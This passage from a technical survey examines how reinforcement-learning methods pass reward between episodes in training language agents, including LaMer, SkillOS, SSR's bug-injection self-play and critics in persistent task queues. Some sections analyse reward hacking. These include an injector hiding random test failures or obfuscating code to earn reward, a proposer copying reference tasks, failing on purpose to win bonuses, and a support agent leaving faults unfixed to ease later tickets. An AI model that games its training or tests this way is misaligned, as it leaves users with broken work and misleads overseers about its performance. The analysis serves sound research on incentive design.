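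While solving a task, an agent might spend extra steps finding out how a tool works so that the document can include it. If that information helps on a later task, this rule gives credit for rewriting the document but not for the steps that uncovered the information. Training discourages those steps if they lower the chance of finishing the current task, just as it discourages cleaning up a shared repository.

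On ALFWorld, the method completed 85.9% of tasks, compared with 79.7% for GRPO. Lu and colleagues also trained a version on the same sequences of tasks without the document. It ended training about 3 points behind the full method and about 3 points ahead of GRPO, so roughly half of the gain came without any carryover. Removing the document also removed the credit for writing it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crediting rule either.

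*SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the roles between two models. The solver performs the tasks and never changes during training, while the curator adds, revises and deletes skills in a library. The curator's reward gives equal weight to the average success on every task after the first in a sequence and the share of its edits that are valid, plus much smaller amounts for brevity and quality. The solver can't learn to use the library more, so any improvement must come from better skills. On ALFWorld, training the curator raised the solver's success rate from 53.1% to 61.2%. Training it on random sequences instead of related tasks raised the rate to only 57.3%. Reward from a later task is weak evidence about an earlier edit if the solver doesn't need that skill for the later task.

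The curator has a problem similar to SAGE's chain bonus, because every edit in a successful sequence gets the same credit, even if the skill never comes up in a later task's search of the library. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) added two conditions. The curator trains on an edit only if a later search returns the skill (or would have without the edit) and the solver then acts differently from how it acts without skills. On ALFWorld, removing both conditions lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the solver. Training on the same share of edits, chosen at random, was no better than training on all of them, so the benefit came from choosing the right edits.

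Both versions of the curator in this comparison get credit from later tasks, and neither rewards the solver for using skills. The comparison therefore supports SAGE's rule of crediting an earlier action for a later success only when there is some sign that the later task used what the action left behind. The original experiments couldn't isolate the effect of that rule.

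## Repeated attempts in which later success is credited to earlier attempts

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method for training agents that get up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the system resets the environment and prompts the agent to write down what went wrong and what to try next. In the next attempt, the agent can read these reflections and a record of what it did before. LaMer is the reverse of a repository that nobody resets, because the environment doesn't persist but reward passes from a later rollout to an earlier one, as it does under SAGE's skill bonus.

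### Credit within a trial

Jiang and colleagues call the whole series of attempts a trial. It ends with the first success or the third failure. An action at step t of attempt n gets credit for

$$
G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}
$$

The first term is the reward that attempt n earns from step t onward. The sum adds the reward from each later attempt m, up to the maximum number of attempts N. The cross-episode discount γ sets how much later attempts count. If γ is 0, only the first term remains. If γ is above 0, the incentivized episode is the whole trial. It ends there because neither memory nor reward passes between trials.

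A successful attempt earns 10 and a failed one earns 0. If a success counts as 1 instead, and there is no discount between steps of the same attempt, the first attempt gets this credit:

| Success comes on | Credit at γ = 0.6 | Credit at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Second attempt | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Third attempt | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| No attempt | 0 | 0 |

Credit of 0.36 doesn't necessarily make the first attempt's actions more likely, because training compares several trials of the same task. Suppose there are eight trials and the baseline is their average credit. If the other seven fail completely, the baseline is 0.045 and the first attempt's advantage is about +0.32. If the other seven succeed on the first attempt, the baseline is 0.92 and the advantage is −0.56.

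A reflection can't affect the attempt it describes, which is already over. LaMer therefore trains the reflection on the reward of the next attempt.

### When an early failure is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the first attempt succeeds. Let W be the credit that the second attempt can expect if the first fails. The first attempt's expected credit is then

$$
p + (1-p)\,\gamma W
$$

W can't exceed 1, because a trial gives credit for only one success. If W stays the same, raising p by one percentage point therefore adds at least 0.4 points of credit when γ is 0.6, and at least 0.1 when γ is 0.9. An agent that could succeed now but delays loses credit if γ is below 1, and can at best break even if γ is 1.

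An early failure can be worthwhile if it raises W. Suppose a Minesweeper agent can either play to win at once or open cells that reveal more about where the mines are. Playing to win succeeds 50% of the time on the first attempt and 20% on each later one, while gathering information succeeds 40% of the time on the first attempt and 70% on each later one. At a discount factor of 0.6, playing to win is worth 0.59 and gathering information 0.70. Under own-episode reward they are worth 0.50 and 0.40, so training would favour playing to win. Gathering information is the better plan when the discount factor is above about 0.3.

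This assumes that the agent can use what it finds out. If its later attempts succeeded 20% of the time under either plan, gathering information would be worth only 0.51. Norman and Clune (2023) argue in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that agents often start training unable to use what they find. Training then teaches them to avoid exploring before they have learned to use the results, so they never learn to. In one test, the first of several options always gave more reward than the average option but less than the best one. An older method that maximizes reward over the whole series collected a reward of 56 on average, while their method, which trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting, collected 128. So even when cross-episode credit makes an early sacrifice worthwhile, the agent may never learn to make it.

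### Results with three attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on groups of eight trials with up to three attempts each. For comparison, they trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning on groups of 24 independent attempts. The tasks included Minesweeper on a six-by-six board with three mines, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Webshop, where the agent must buy a product that matches a description. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the best of four ordinary methods and the algorithm LaMer uses for its updates. The last column, calculated from the previous three, gives the first attempt's average credit at a discount of 0.6.

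| Task and training | Success on first attempt (%) | Within two (%) | Within three (%) | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 | 0.43 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 0.50 |
| Minesweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 | 0.54 |
| Minesweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 | 0.60 |
| Webshop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 | 0.74 |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 0.79 |

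In Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer's agent did worse on the first attempt but much better within three attempts. By LaMer's own measure, the later gains outweighed the initial loss. In Minesweeper, the agent lost 0.079 of credit on the first attempt and gained 0.144 on the later ones. The same success rates would favour LaMer at any discount factor above about 0.36 in Minesweeper and 0.33 in Webshop. In Sokoban, the agent did no worse on the first attempt.

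After failing its first attempt at Minesweeper, LaMer's agent went on to succeed in 54% of cases, compared with 6% for the ordinary agent, which had no memory of its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinary agent the same kind of memory during testing, its success rate within three attempts rose from 55.1% to 60.4% in Minesweeper and fell from 75.2% to 74.0% in Webshop. Memory alone therefore explains little of LaMer's gain. But the ordinary agent had never trained with such a memory, so LaMer's advantage could come from training with memory as well as from crediting later success to earlier attempts.

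In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of cross-episode credit from the effect of seeing earlier attempts. Their agent answers a question by searching Wikipedia, reflects, and answers again without finding out whether it was right. They trained one version with full credit for later answers (a discount of 1) and another with none (a discount of 0), and both versions could see their earlier attempts during training. The version with full credit did better on all seven sets of questions. It averaged 46.0% and the other averaged 43.8%, so cross-episode credit added about 2 points in this setting.

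### Whether the agent learned to give up early success

Jiang and colleagues take LaMer's results as a sign that the agent learned to explore in early attempts. The pattern across tasks fits this reading. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, so a first attempt has no hidden facts to uncover, whereas Minesweeper hides the mines and Webshop hides most products until the agent searches. LaMer's agents also varied more in behavior between runs than ordinary agents did. But this is weak evidence of information gathering, because the untrained model varied most and solved only 4.5% of Minesweeper boards on the first attempt.

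The first-attempt loss also didn't recur with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. LaMer's agent solved 47.7% of Minesweeper boards on the first attempt, compared with 39.1% for GiGPO. In Sokoban, the figures were 17.6% and 5.9%. Cross-episode credit therefore doesn't have to lower first-attempt success, even in a game with hidden information such as Minesweeper.

Less practice could explain the loss with Qwen3-4B. For each task, ordinary training uses 24 first attempts and LaMer uses eight. In LaMer's other attempts, the agent can see a record of earlier failure, which makes them a different problem. LaMer may also use fewer attempts overall, because a trial stops when the agent succeeds. At the final Minesweeper success rates, eight trials would contain about 15 attempts.

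*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible cause. It studies training that rewards a model for succeeding at least once in k independent attempts, which puts more weight on tasks the model rarely solves. Because all tasks share the same model parameters, improving on the hard ones can make the model worse at the easy ones. Average first-attempt success can then fall even though the model gains nothing on any task by failing its first attempt. With three attempts, a task the model solves 10% of the time gets 81 times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. If LaMer's attempts were independent, its objective would also give a ratio of 81 at a discount of 1, but only about 3.7 at a discount of 0.6. The effect is therefore probably weaker in LaMer, though it could still account for part of the loss.

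It is plausible but unproven that LaMer's agent learned to give up some first-attempt success in Minesweeper and Webshop to do better on later attempts. A more direct test would be to give it the record of an ordinary agent's failed first attempt, and compare how often it then succeeds with how often it succeeds after its own failures on the same boards. If the rates were equal, its own first attempts would be no more informative than the ordinary agent's, and its lower success rate on them would have gained it nothing.

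### Changing the discount and the memory

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with different discounts. For success within three attempts, 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 in Minesweeper. They suggest that Minesweeper benefits from credit that reaches across more attempts because it requires more strategic exploration. Higher discounts did not always do better on this measure, even though at a discount of 1 the objective would be exactly the chance of success within three attempts. One likely reason is noise, because a high discount gives the first attempt a lot of credit for later successes that it may have done little to cause.

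The content of the memory mattered too. These are the success rates within three attempts:

| What the agent can read | Sokoban (%) | Minesweeper (%) | Webshop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier attempts | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

LaMer worked best when only reflections carried over between attempts. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because reflections are shorter and more focused. When only the record carried over, LaMer did worse in Sokoban than ordinary training, which reached 44.1%. Crediting earlier attempts with later success evidently helps little if the agent can't make good use of what carries over. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

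### From one maze to a sequence of different tasks

Crediting reward across a trial is an older idea than language-model agents. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) defined a trial as a series of episodes in one fixed environment and trained a neural network to maximize its total reward over the trial. The network kept its internal state between episodes but not between trials. In one test, it had to find a target in a maze that stayed the same for the whole trial. The best strategy was to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. RL² is also the older method that did poorly in Norman and Clune's test. LaMer uses the same structure, with written text in place of the network's internal state.

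The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a model to answer mathematics problems twice. Ordinary training improved both answers, but the model learned to give its best answer first and seldom change it, which is nearly the opposite of sacrificing the first answer. The remedy included a bonus on the second answer, equal to α times the improvement over the first. Unlike LaMer's reward, this bonus could reward deliberate failure. If training credited the first answer with the rewards for both, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 1 + α, while two right answers would earn 2. Failing first would therefore earn more whenever α exceeded 1, as the researchers preferred, even if the failure provided no useful information. The trained model showed no sign of failing deliberately. Its first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%,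 and its second-answer accuracy reached 64.4%.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add up the successes in a trial of three attempts without discounting later ones. An early failure therefore lowers the total reward by a full point, whereas in LaMer a failure followed immediately by a success lowers it by 0.4. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games and tested it on two new ones. On the third attempt it solved 55% of mazes and 59% of code-breaking puzzles, compared with 45% and 21% for a model trained on single attempts. First-attempt success could fall in a 14-billion-parameter version, and they think this may reflect early information gathering. The evidence for extra exploration is modest. After a failed first attempt, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 4.7 new states on its second, compared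 with 4.1 for the model trained on single attempts.

The method gives every action in a trial the same credit, so actions on the third attempt also get credit for a success on the first. Those actions can't affect the earlier success, so for them it is like random variation in the start state. As in Krueger's game, it adds noise but doesn't favour any action on average.

Developers can also encourage later success without penalizing early failure. In one variant, Xiao and colleagues rewarded the first two attempts only for the results of later ones. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 43.2% on a set of questions that need long searches, but lowered it on the other seven sets. *MAGE* (2026) similarly bases its advantages on the last of several games against the same opponent.

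*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended cross-episode credit from repeated attempts to different tasks in the same environment. In one of its games, the agent crosses a frozen grid using four buttons without knowing which direction each one moves it. The directions stay the same throughout a sequence of tasks, and after each task the agent can update a written hint for the next. Training credits each task with the average of its own reward and the rewards of all later tasks, and compares that average with those of tasks at the same position in other sequences. Success on the fourth task rose from 28% to 76%. Success on the first task also rose, from 18% to 45%, perhaps because finding out what a button does also helps with the current task.

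## One model that plants bugs and then repairs them

In LaMer and SkillRise, an earlier rollout earned credit when a later one succeeded. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mostly reverses this. In its method, SSR, one model plants a bug in a software repository and then tries to repair it in several later rollouts. The rollout that planted the bug earns more reward when fewer repairs succeed, as long as at least one does. SSR also turns failed repairs into new tasks, but a failed repair earns no reward from later attempts at those tasks.

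### One bug from planting to scoring

SSR starts from container images, each holding a repository and the packages it needs. The model receives no problem descriptions and no instructions on which tests to use or how to run them. It acts as injector or repairer depending on the prompt. Both roles use the same weights and the same tools, mainly a command line and a file editor.

Suppose the repository is a library for handling dates. The injector explores the code, works out how to run the tests, and deletes the code for time zones from several files. Under a second version of the prompt, it instead undoes old bug fixes found in the repository's history. It then removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug, because real bugs often escape a project's tests. It submits five files: a patch containing the bug, a patch that weakens the tests, a script that runs the tests, a program that turns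 the output into a list of passes and failures, and a list of the relevant test files.

The system checks the bug by running the tests. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is in place, and some of those failures must disappear when the tests are weakened. The bug must also change a minimum number of files, and each changed file must contribute to the test failures. To check this, the system restores one changed file at a time and confirms that at least one failing test passes again.

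If the bug passes these checks, the system applies both patches to the original repository. It then replaces the version history with a single new commit so that the repairer can't read the fix there, as SWE-bench agents could. The repairer gets the damaged library, with the text of the missing tests as the problem description, and submits a patch.

To score that patch, the system rebuilds the damaged library from the original, applies the patch, and restores the original test files before running them, so a repairer gains nothing by editing those files. The reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise, and the model typically makes eight attempts at each bug. The tasks are chained because the injector's files determine the start state of all eight attempts.

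### Reward for bugs that are hard to fix

Let s be the solve rate, the share of attempts that repair the bug. The injector's reward, which Wei and colleagues adapted from *Absolute Zero*, an earlier method in which a model sets itself coding tasks, is

$$
r_{\text{inject}} =
\begin{cases}
1-s-\alpha s & \text{if some attempts succeed and others fail}\\
-\alpha & \text{if all attempts succeed or all fail}\\
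-1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks}
\end{cases}
$$

They set the penalty α to 0.8. With eight attempts, a valid bug earns:

| Successful repairs | Solve rate | Injector's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 7/8 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.8 |

After the first successful repair, each additional one lowers the injector's reward by 0.225. This is cross-episode credit, because the results of eight later rollouts change the update to the rollout that planted the bug. The incentivized episode for planting a bug therefore includes the attempts to repair it.

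The best result for the injector is one success in eight, but a bug that each attempt has a 1/8 chance of fixing will often defeat all eight. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues work out what the injector should aim for. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the formula gives an average reward of

$$
R(p) = 1 - 1.8\,\bigl[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\bigr]
$$

where the last term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. When p is 1/8, that chance is 34% and the average reward is only 0.16. When p is 1/4, the chance is 10% and the average is 0.37. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2, and solving the equation gives about 0.26. The injector loses little by missing it, since any p between 0.15 and 0.40 brings an average reward between 0.24 and 0.37.

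### A failed repair as the next start state

When a repair fails, SSR can apply the failed patch on top of the original bug and give the result to the repairer as a new task. Wei and colleagues call this a higher-order bug. They wanted tasks that resemble the mistakes developers make while writing code, because a repairer trained only on deleted code mostly learns to restore what was removed. They stop at the second order, so a failed repair of a higher-order bug doesn't create another task.

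Suppose two attempts to fix the bug in the date library fail. One leaves code that five of eight later attempts can fix, and the other leaves code that only one of eight can fix. Both failed attempts earn −1 and have the same advantage when training compares them with the other attempts at the original bug. The rewards that later attempts earn don't change the update for these two. The code therefore carries over between episodes without cross-episode credit, as it does in a repository that nobody resets.

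A repairer can also influence the next task only by failing, which lowers its reward by 2 points. If it is going to fail anyway, training gives it no reason to leave the code in better or worse condition. Applying the injector's formula to failed repairs would change that. The messy patch would receive 0.775 in addition to its −1 and the other patch would lose a further 0.125, so a repairer that couldn't fix a bug would learn to make it harder to fix.

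### Whether either role gains by helping or hindering the other

Wei and colleagues describe the two roles' incentives as opposed, since a higher solve rate s raises the repairer's expected reward, 2s − 1, and lowers the injector's. But because the roles share weights, it may seem that the model could learn to make them cooperate. The repairer could fail on purpose to raise the injector's reward, or the injector could plant easy bugs to raise the repairer's. The update determines which of these incentives training acts on.

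SSR uses the training algorithm from *CWM* (2025), the report on the 32-billion-parameter coding model that SSR starts from. It is a variant of GRPO with one reward at the end of each rollout. If x is the injector's rollout and y₁ to y₈ are the repair attempts, one bug contributes roughly

$$
A_{\text{inject}}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{8} (r_j - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)
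$$

The first advantage comes from the injector's reward. In the second part, each attempt's own reward is compared with the average of the eight.

If a repairer fails on purpose and at least one other attempt succeeds, the injector's reward rises by 0.225. But that gain appears only in the first part, where it makes planting the bug more likely. In the second part, the deliberate failure lowers its own advantage by 1.75, so training makes such failures less likely.

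An injector that plants an easy bug raises the repairers' rewards but gets no credit for them. The higher rewards don't give the repairers an advantage either, because all eight face the same bug and the baseline rises with their scores.

So training rewards the injector for hindering the repairer, up to the point where no repair attempt succeeds, but doesn't reward the repairer for helping or hindering the injector. This would also be true if each role had its own weights. With shared weights, the full gradient of the injector's expected reward would include another term for how the weights affect the repairs. SSR's update omits this term, much as the own-episode gradient in Krueger's game omits the start-state term.

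If training added the average repair reward to the injector's own, the injector would do best by planting bugs that every attempt fixes, because its total for any bug with at least one success would be (1 − 1.8s) + (2s − 1), or 0.2s. A repairer credited with the injector's reward as well as its own would still have no reason to fail on purpose, since failing would lower its own reward by 2 points and raise the injector's by only 0.225.

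Training in one role can still affect the other through generalization, since both use the same weights. When Wei and colleagues trained the model only to plant bugs, it got worse at repairing them. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, compared shared and separate weights using a 7-billion-parameter model that planted and repaired bugs in short Python programs. Sharing weights made little difference. After ordinary self-play, the model fixed 20.9% of test bugs with shared weights and 19.6% with separate ones. In an improved version, which also used a set of realistic bugs, the figures were 35.5% and 34.8%. Ordinary self-play drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs with either shared or separate weights. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends on whether tests pass and not on whether a bug resembles a real one.

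### How an injector could earn reward without teaching anything

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable injector could earn its best average reward whatever the repairer does. If it can change the tests, it can write one that passes at random with the probability that earns that reward. Requiring repeatable results doesn't prevent this, because the injector can derive the random number from the text of the submitted code. Results then vary between repairs, but any given repair gets the same result every time. The injector can also add an exception so that the original code always passes.

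If the tests are fixed, the injector can hide the random failure in the program itself and make the whole codebase so obscure that the repairer can't find it. The repairer then can't do better than leaving the code alone. With eight attempts, this injector would earn an average reward of about 0.37 per bug. The repairer would learn nothing, because only luck would separate its successful attempts from its failed ones.

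SSR restores the test files, which blocks the simplest version of this trick. But the injector also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, so it could in principle hide the trick in either of those. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical and suggest that even a superintelligent injector might not find them if it were unaware of its training situation.

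Another strategy requires less freedom. The injector picks one kind of problem with adjustable difficulty, such as multiplying ever longer numbers or finding one type of bug under ever more obscure code. It can also chain several moderately hard problems and require the repairer to solve them all. As the repairer improves, the injector raises the difficulty to keep the solve rate on target, but the repairer practises only one narrow skill. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues recommend drawing on large and varied collections of real code and keeping the injector close to its original instructions, so that training doesn't fully maximize its reward.

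A simpler shortcut did appear in *CompassPlay* (2026), which trains a proposer to write tasks for a solver. The proposer gets a higher reward if training on its task would move the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on a reference task. In a theorem-proving experiment where the proposer could see the reference theorem, 96% of its eligible proposals were near copies of that theorem by iteration 75. The researchers reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty.

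### Results with and without the solve-rate signal

Wei and colleagues trained the model for 150 steps, typically using 512 GPUs per run. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 public tasks. Throughout the run, it scored higher than the same model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests, even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and SSR's training tasks did not.

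To measure the solve-rate signal's contribution, Wei and colleagues trained another version in which the injector earned +1 for every bug that passed the checks and −1 for every bug that failed. The checks need no repair attempts, so this reward depends only on the injector's own episode. The bugs still carry over and the roles still share weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of cross-episode credit. The full reward did only slightly better, a difference they consider largely negligible. By contrast, a similar comparison by Xiao and colleagues for a search agent found a gain of about 2 points.

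Wei and colleagues suggest that the injector's reward is noisy and, as a single number, carries little information about what made a bug hard. Under their formula, the average reward is 0.37 for bugs with a true solve rate of 25% and 0.09 for bugs with a rate of 50%, but the standard deviations of individual rewards are about 0.45 and 0.32. It takes about four bugs of each kind for the difference in average reward to be as large as its standard error. The injector can learn to avoid invalid bugs much more easily, because their reward is always −1.

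The repairer may also not need carefully chosen bugs. A bug that all eight attempts fix, or that none of them fix, wastes computing time but doesn't reinforce the wrong behavior.

The ablation measured how well the model repaired bugs, so it doesn't show whether the signal changed the injector. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to plant harder bugs was present, but the injector may not have pursued it. The injector in Choi and colleagues' experiment did pursue it, because when they held the repairer fixed, bugs from later versions of the injector were harder to repair. Yet ordinary self-play scored 29.1%, only slightly above the 27.9% from training a repairer on bugs from an untrained injector. Theaforementioned 27.9% repairer also had the advantage of practising on some realistic bugs. A reward link can thus change an injector's behaviour without improving the repairer much.

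Most related results also show small effects. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), leaving the proposer untrained lowered overall performance by 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* used the same set-up to compare training the solver alone with training both models and rewarding the proposer for difficult tasks. Average coding accuracy was higher with the difficulty reward (56.9% against 55.0%), but mathematics accuracy was slightly lower (47.7% against 48.0%). The solver-only version was run only once. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) is more favourable to training the proposer. On optimization problems, the solver did worse when the proposer was untrained or received a simple right-or-wrong reward instead of a graded one.

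The supply of new bugs may have mattered more in SSR than rewarding the injector for their difficulty. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one that kept planting new ones, though the second model also practiced planting bugs. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the injector tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the repairer learned least. The repairer learned most when some prompts asked the injector to delete code and others asked it to undo past changes.

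### Separate models and a frozen teacher

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train the injector and the repairer as separate models, both starting from the same 30-billion-parameter coding model. A third model, the teacher, attempts the same repairs, but its weights stay fixed. They added it because the repairer could learn nothing from many of the planted bugs. In a preliminary test with 63 bugs and four attempts at each, the repairer failed every attempt on 47 and passed every attempt on 3. The teacher solved 17 of those 47 at least once.

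If the repairer fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the repairer trains on the teacher's successful repairs. It then tries the selected bugs again. Those with mixed results go into reinforcement learning if the teacher did better than the repairer. The injector earns 1 for a valid bug used in either kind of training, 0 for a valid bug that isn't used, and between 0 and −1 for an invalid bug, depending on the fault.

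The next table compares this reward with SSR's formula for four attempts, assuming the repairer's results stay the same after it learns from the teacher.

| Repairer's successes | Teacher's successes | SSR's reward | SWE-growth's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.8 | 0 |

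SWE-growth also uses cross-episode credit. A bug may qualify through attempts the repairer makes after learning from the teacher, so an injection's incentivized episode can extend past an update to the repairer's weights. Using separate models for injection and repair prevents training in one role from directly changing behaviour in the other, but credit assignment stays the same. The injector's reward still depends on later repairs, and the repairer's reward depends only on its own repairs.

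The injector earns the same reward whether or not the repairer improves by practising on its bug. SOAR, another method, rewards the solver's improvement directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and measures how much the copy improves. This takes far more compute per step than CompassPlay, which only estimates the improvement. In *CompassPlay*'s reimplementation, 20 steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of CompassPlay took 95. By Carlsmith's definition, SOAR's measurement extends the incentivized episode to the solver's later performance, but CompassPlay's estimate does not.

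SWE-growth raised the repairer's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. Liang and colleagues' implementation of SSR reached 29.1%, or 29.9% with teacher demonstrations. This comparison doesn't test the value of separate weights, because the SSR version with demonstrations started from the same separate injector and repairer as SWE-growth. The two differed in how they chose tasks and rewarded the injector. Task choice explains at least part of the gap, since the score was 31.0% when the second round used all bugs with mixed results, whether or not the teacher did better. Training was brief, with only nine reinforcement-learning updates in the first round. As with SAGE, repeated tests of the same models don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

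Liang and colleagues also compared bugs from a trained injector with bugs from a frozen one. Among bugs with mixed results, the teacher did better than the repairer on all 9 from the trained injector and on 6 of 10 from the frozen one, a change the reward favours. But the share of bugs that the repairer fixed in all four attempts also rose, from 8.7% to 24.0%, although such bugs earn the injector nothing. The samples are so small that chance could explain much of either change. Liang and colleagues didn't train a separate repairer on each set of bugs, so it isn't clear how much the injector's training contributed to the repairer's gains.

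## A task queue that never resets

SAGE, LaMer and SSR use formulas written to pass reward between rollouts. A critic can do the same without a special formula, depending on how the training software handles the end of a rollout. Suppose an agent answers a company's support tickets, and its developers call each ticket an episode. The agent works in one account that nobody resets, so its changes to settings, customer records and saved replies are still there when the next ticket arrives.

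### Endings and cut-offs

After each action, an algorithm with a critic computes

$$
\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)
$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action, $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come from state $s$, and γ is the discount on later reward. A positive difference means that the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. PPO computes the action's advantage by adding up these differences from that action onwards, usually giving later ones less weight. The last action of a rollout has no recorded next step, so the software must fill in a value for $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$.

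Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the task really ended, as when a robot falls over for good, no more reward is available, so the software should add nothing. If the software cut off a task that could have gone on, it should add the critic's estimate of future reward from the state where the task stopped.

In their experiments with a simulated one-legged robot, reward stopped at a fixed time. When the robot could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have led to a fall had the run continued. When the critic's estimate was added at each cut-off, a robot trained on stretches of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

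Pardo and colleagues still reset the robot after each cut-off, so the estimate covered what would have happened if the same run had continued. In the ticket queue, the run continues with another ticket. If the software treats the end of a ticket as a cut-off and adds the critic's estimate for the account as the agent leaves it, the agent's actions can get credit for reward expected from later tickets. They get no such credit if the software treats the end of the ticket as a true ending.

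The estimate must also include reward from later tickets. A critic trained only on reward within single tickets will predict about zero once a ticket is finished, because no reward from that ticket remains. To predict reward from later tickets, it needs training targets that run past the end of the current ticket and inputs that include the parts of the account that affect later work.

### A quick fix or a tidy one

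Suppose a customer can't log in because of a faulty security rule. The agent can exempt this customer from the rule, or it can correct the rule and record the change. Correcting the rule takes longer and sometimes fails, so it earns less on average on this ticket, but it makes the next ticket easier. A success on the next ticket earns a reward of 1.

| | Quick fix | Tidy fix |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for this ticket | 1 | 0.8 |
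| Chance of success on the next ticket | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Credit if the software adds nothing | 1 | 0.8 |
| Credit with the next ticket added at a discount of 0.95 | 1.475 | 1.655 |

If only the current episode's reward counts, the quick fix is better by 0.2. If the next ticket's reward also counts, the tidy fix is better by 0.18, although the account, the actions and the scores are the same. The two fixes are equal at a discount factor of 0.5.

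This calculation assumes an accurate critic, because the update to the first ticket uses the critic's prediction, not the actual result of the second. If the critic had learned only half of the real difference and predicted 0.6 after a quick fix and 0.8 after a tidy one, the quick fix would still score higher by 0.01. A new critic hasn't learned any difference yet, so training may start by making tidy fixes rarer, which leaves the critic with fewer examples of their benefit. The critic may also give credit for long notes that help nobody if long notes have often preceded success, at least until the results of later tickets correct it.

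The result also depends on how often the discount is applied. The example applies 0.95 once per ticket, but training software usually discounts each turn or each token. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents with a critic, uses 0.95 per turn for one of its two kinds of estimate. At that rate, a reward 20 turns away counts for only 36% of its value, and the quick fix again has the higher discounted return. The tidy fix has the higher return only if the next ticket's reward arrives within 13 turns.

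A discount of 1 would avoid this, but the total reward in an endless queue would then be infinite. Average-reward methods instead subtract the long-run average from each reward and add up what is left. Suppose tidying always lowers the current ticket's expected reward by 0.2 and helps only the next ticket, and the 0.5 and 0.9 in the table are the chances of success with a quick fix. An agent that always makes quick fixes averages 0.5 per ticket, and one that always tidies averages 0.7. An average-reward method therefore favours tidying by the same 0.2. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that such methods suit endless tasks better, because common discounted methods find different policies depending on the discount and don't in general maximize average reward.

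Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, tested an average-reward learning algorithm on a queue. Customers worth 1, 2, 4 or 8 points wait for one of ten servers, and the agent accepts or rejects whoever is at the front. Accepting always gives more immediate reward, but it occupies a server that a more valuable customer may soon need. The agent quickly learned to accept everyone, which earns about 2.2 points per step. It then became more selective and reached about 2.6, close to the best possible 2.7.

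### Leaving easy tickets for later

Turning customers away was the right strategy in that game, but a company may not want its support agent to learn to do that. If the critic carries reward between tickets, training reinforces whatever raises later scores, including ways of making later tickets easier that don't help customers.

Suppose the agent notices a second, simple fault while repairing the first, and could repair it in the same visit without lowering its score. If it repairs both, the next ticket is an ordinary one with a 60% chance of success. If it leaves the second fault, the customer reports it, and that report becomes the next ticket, with a 95% chance of success.

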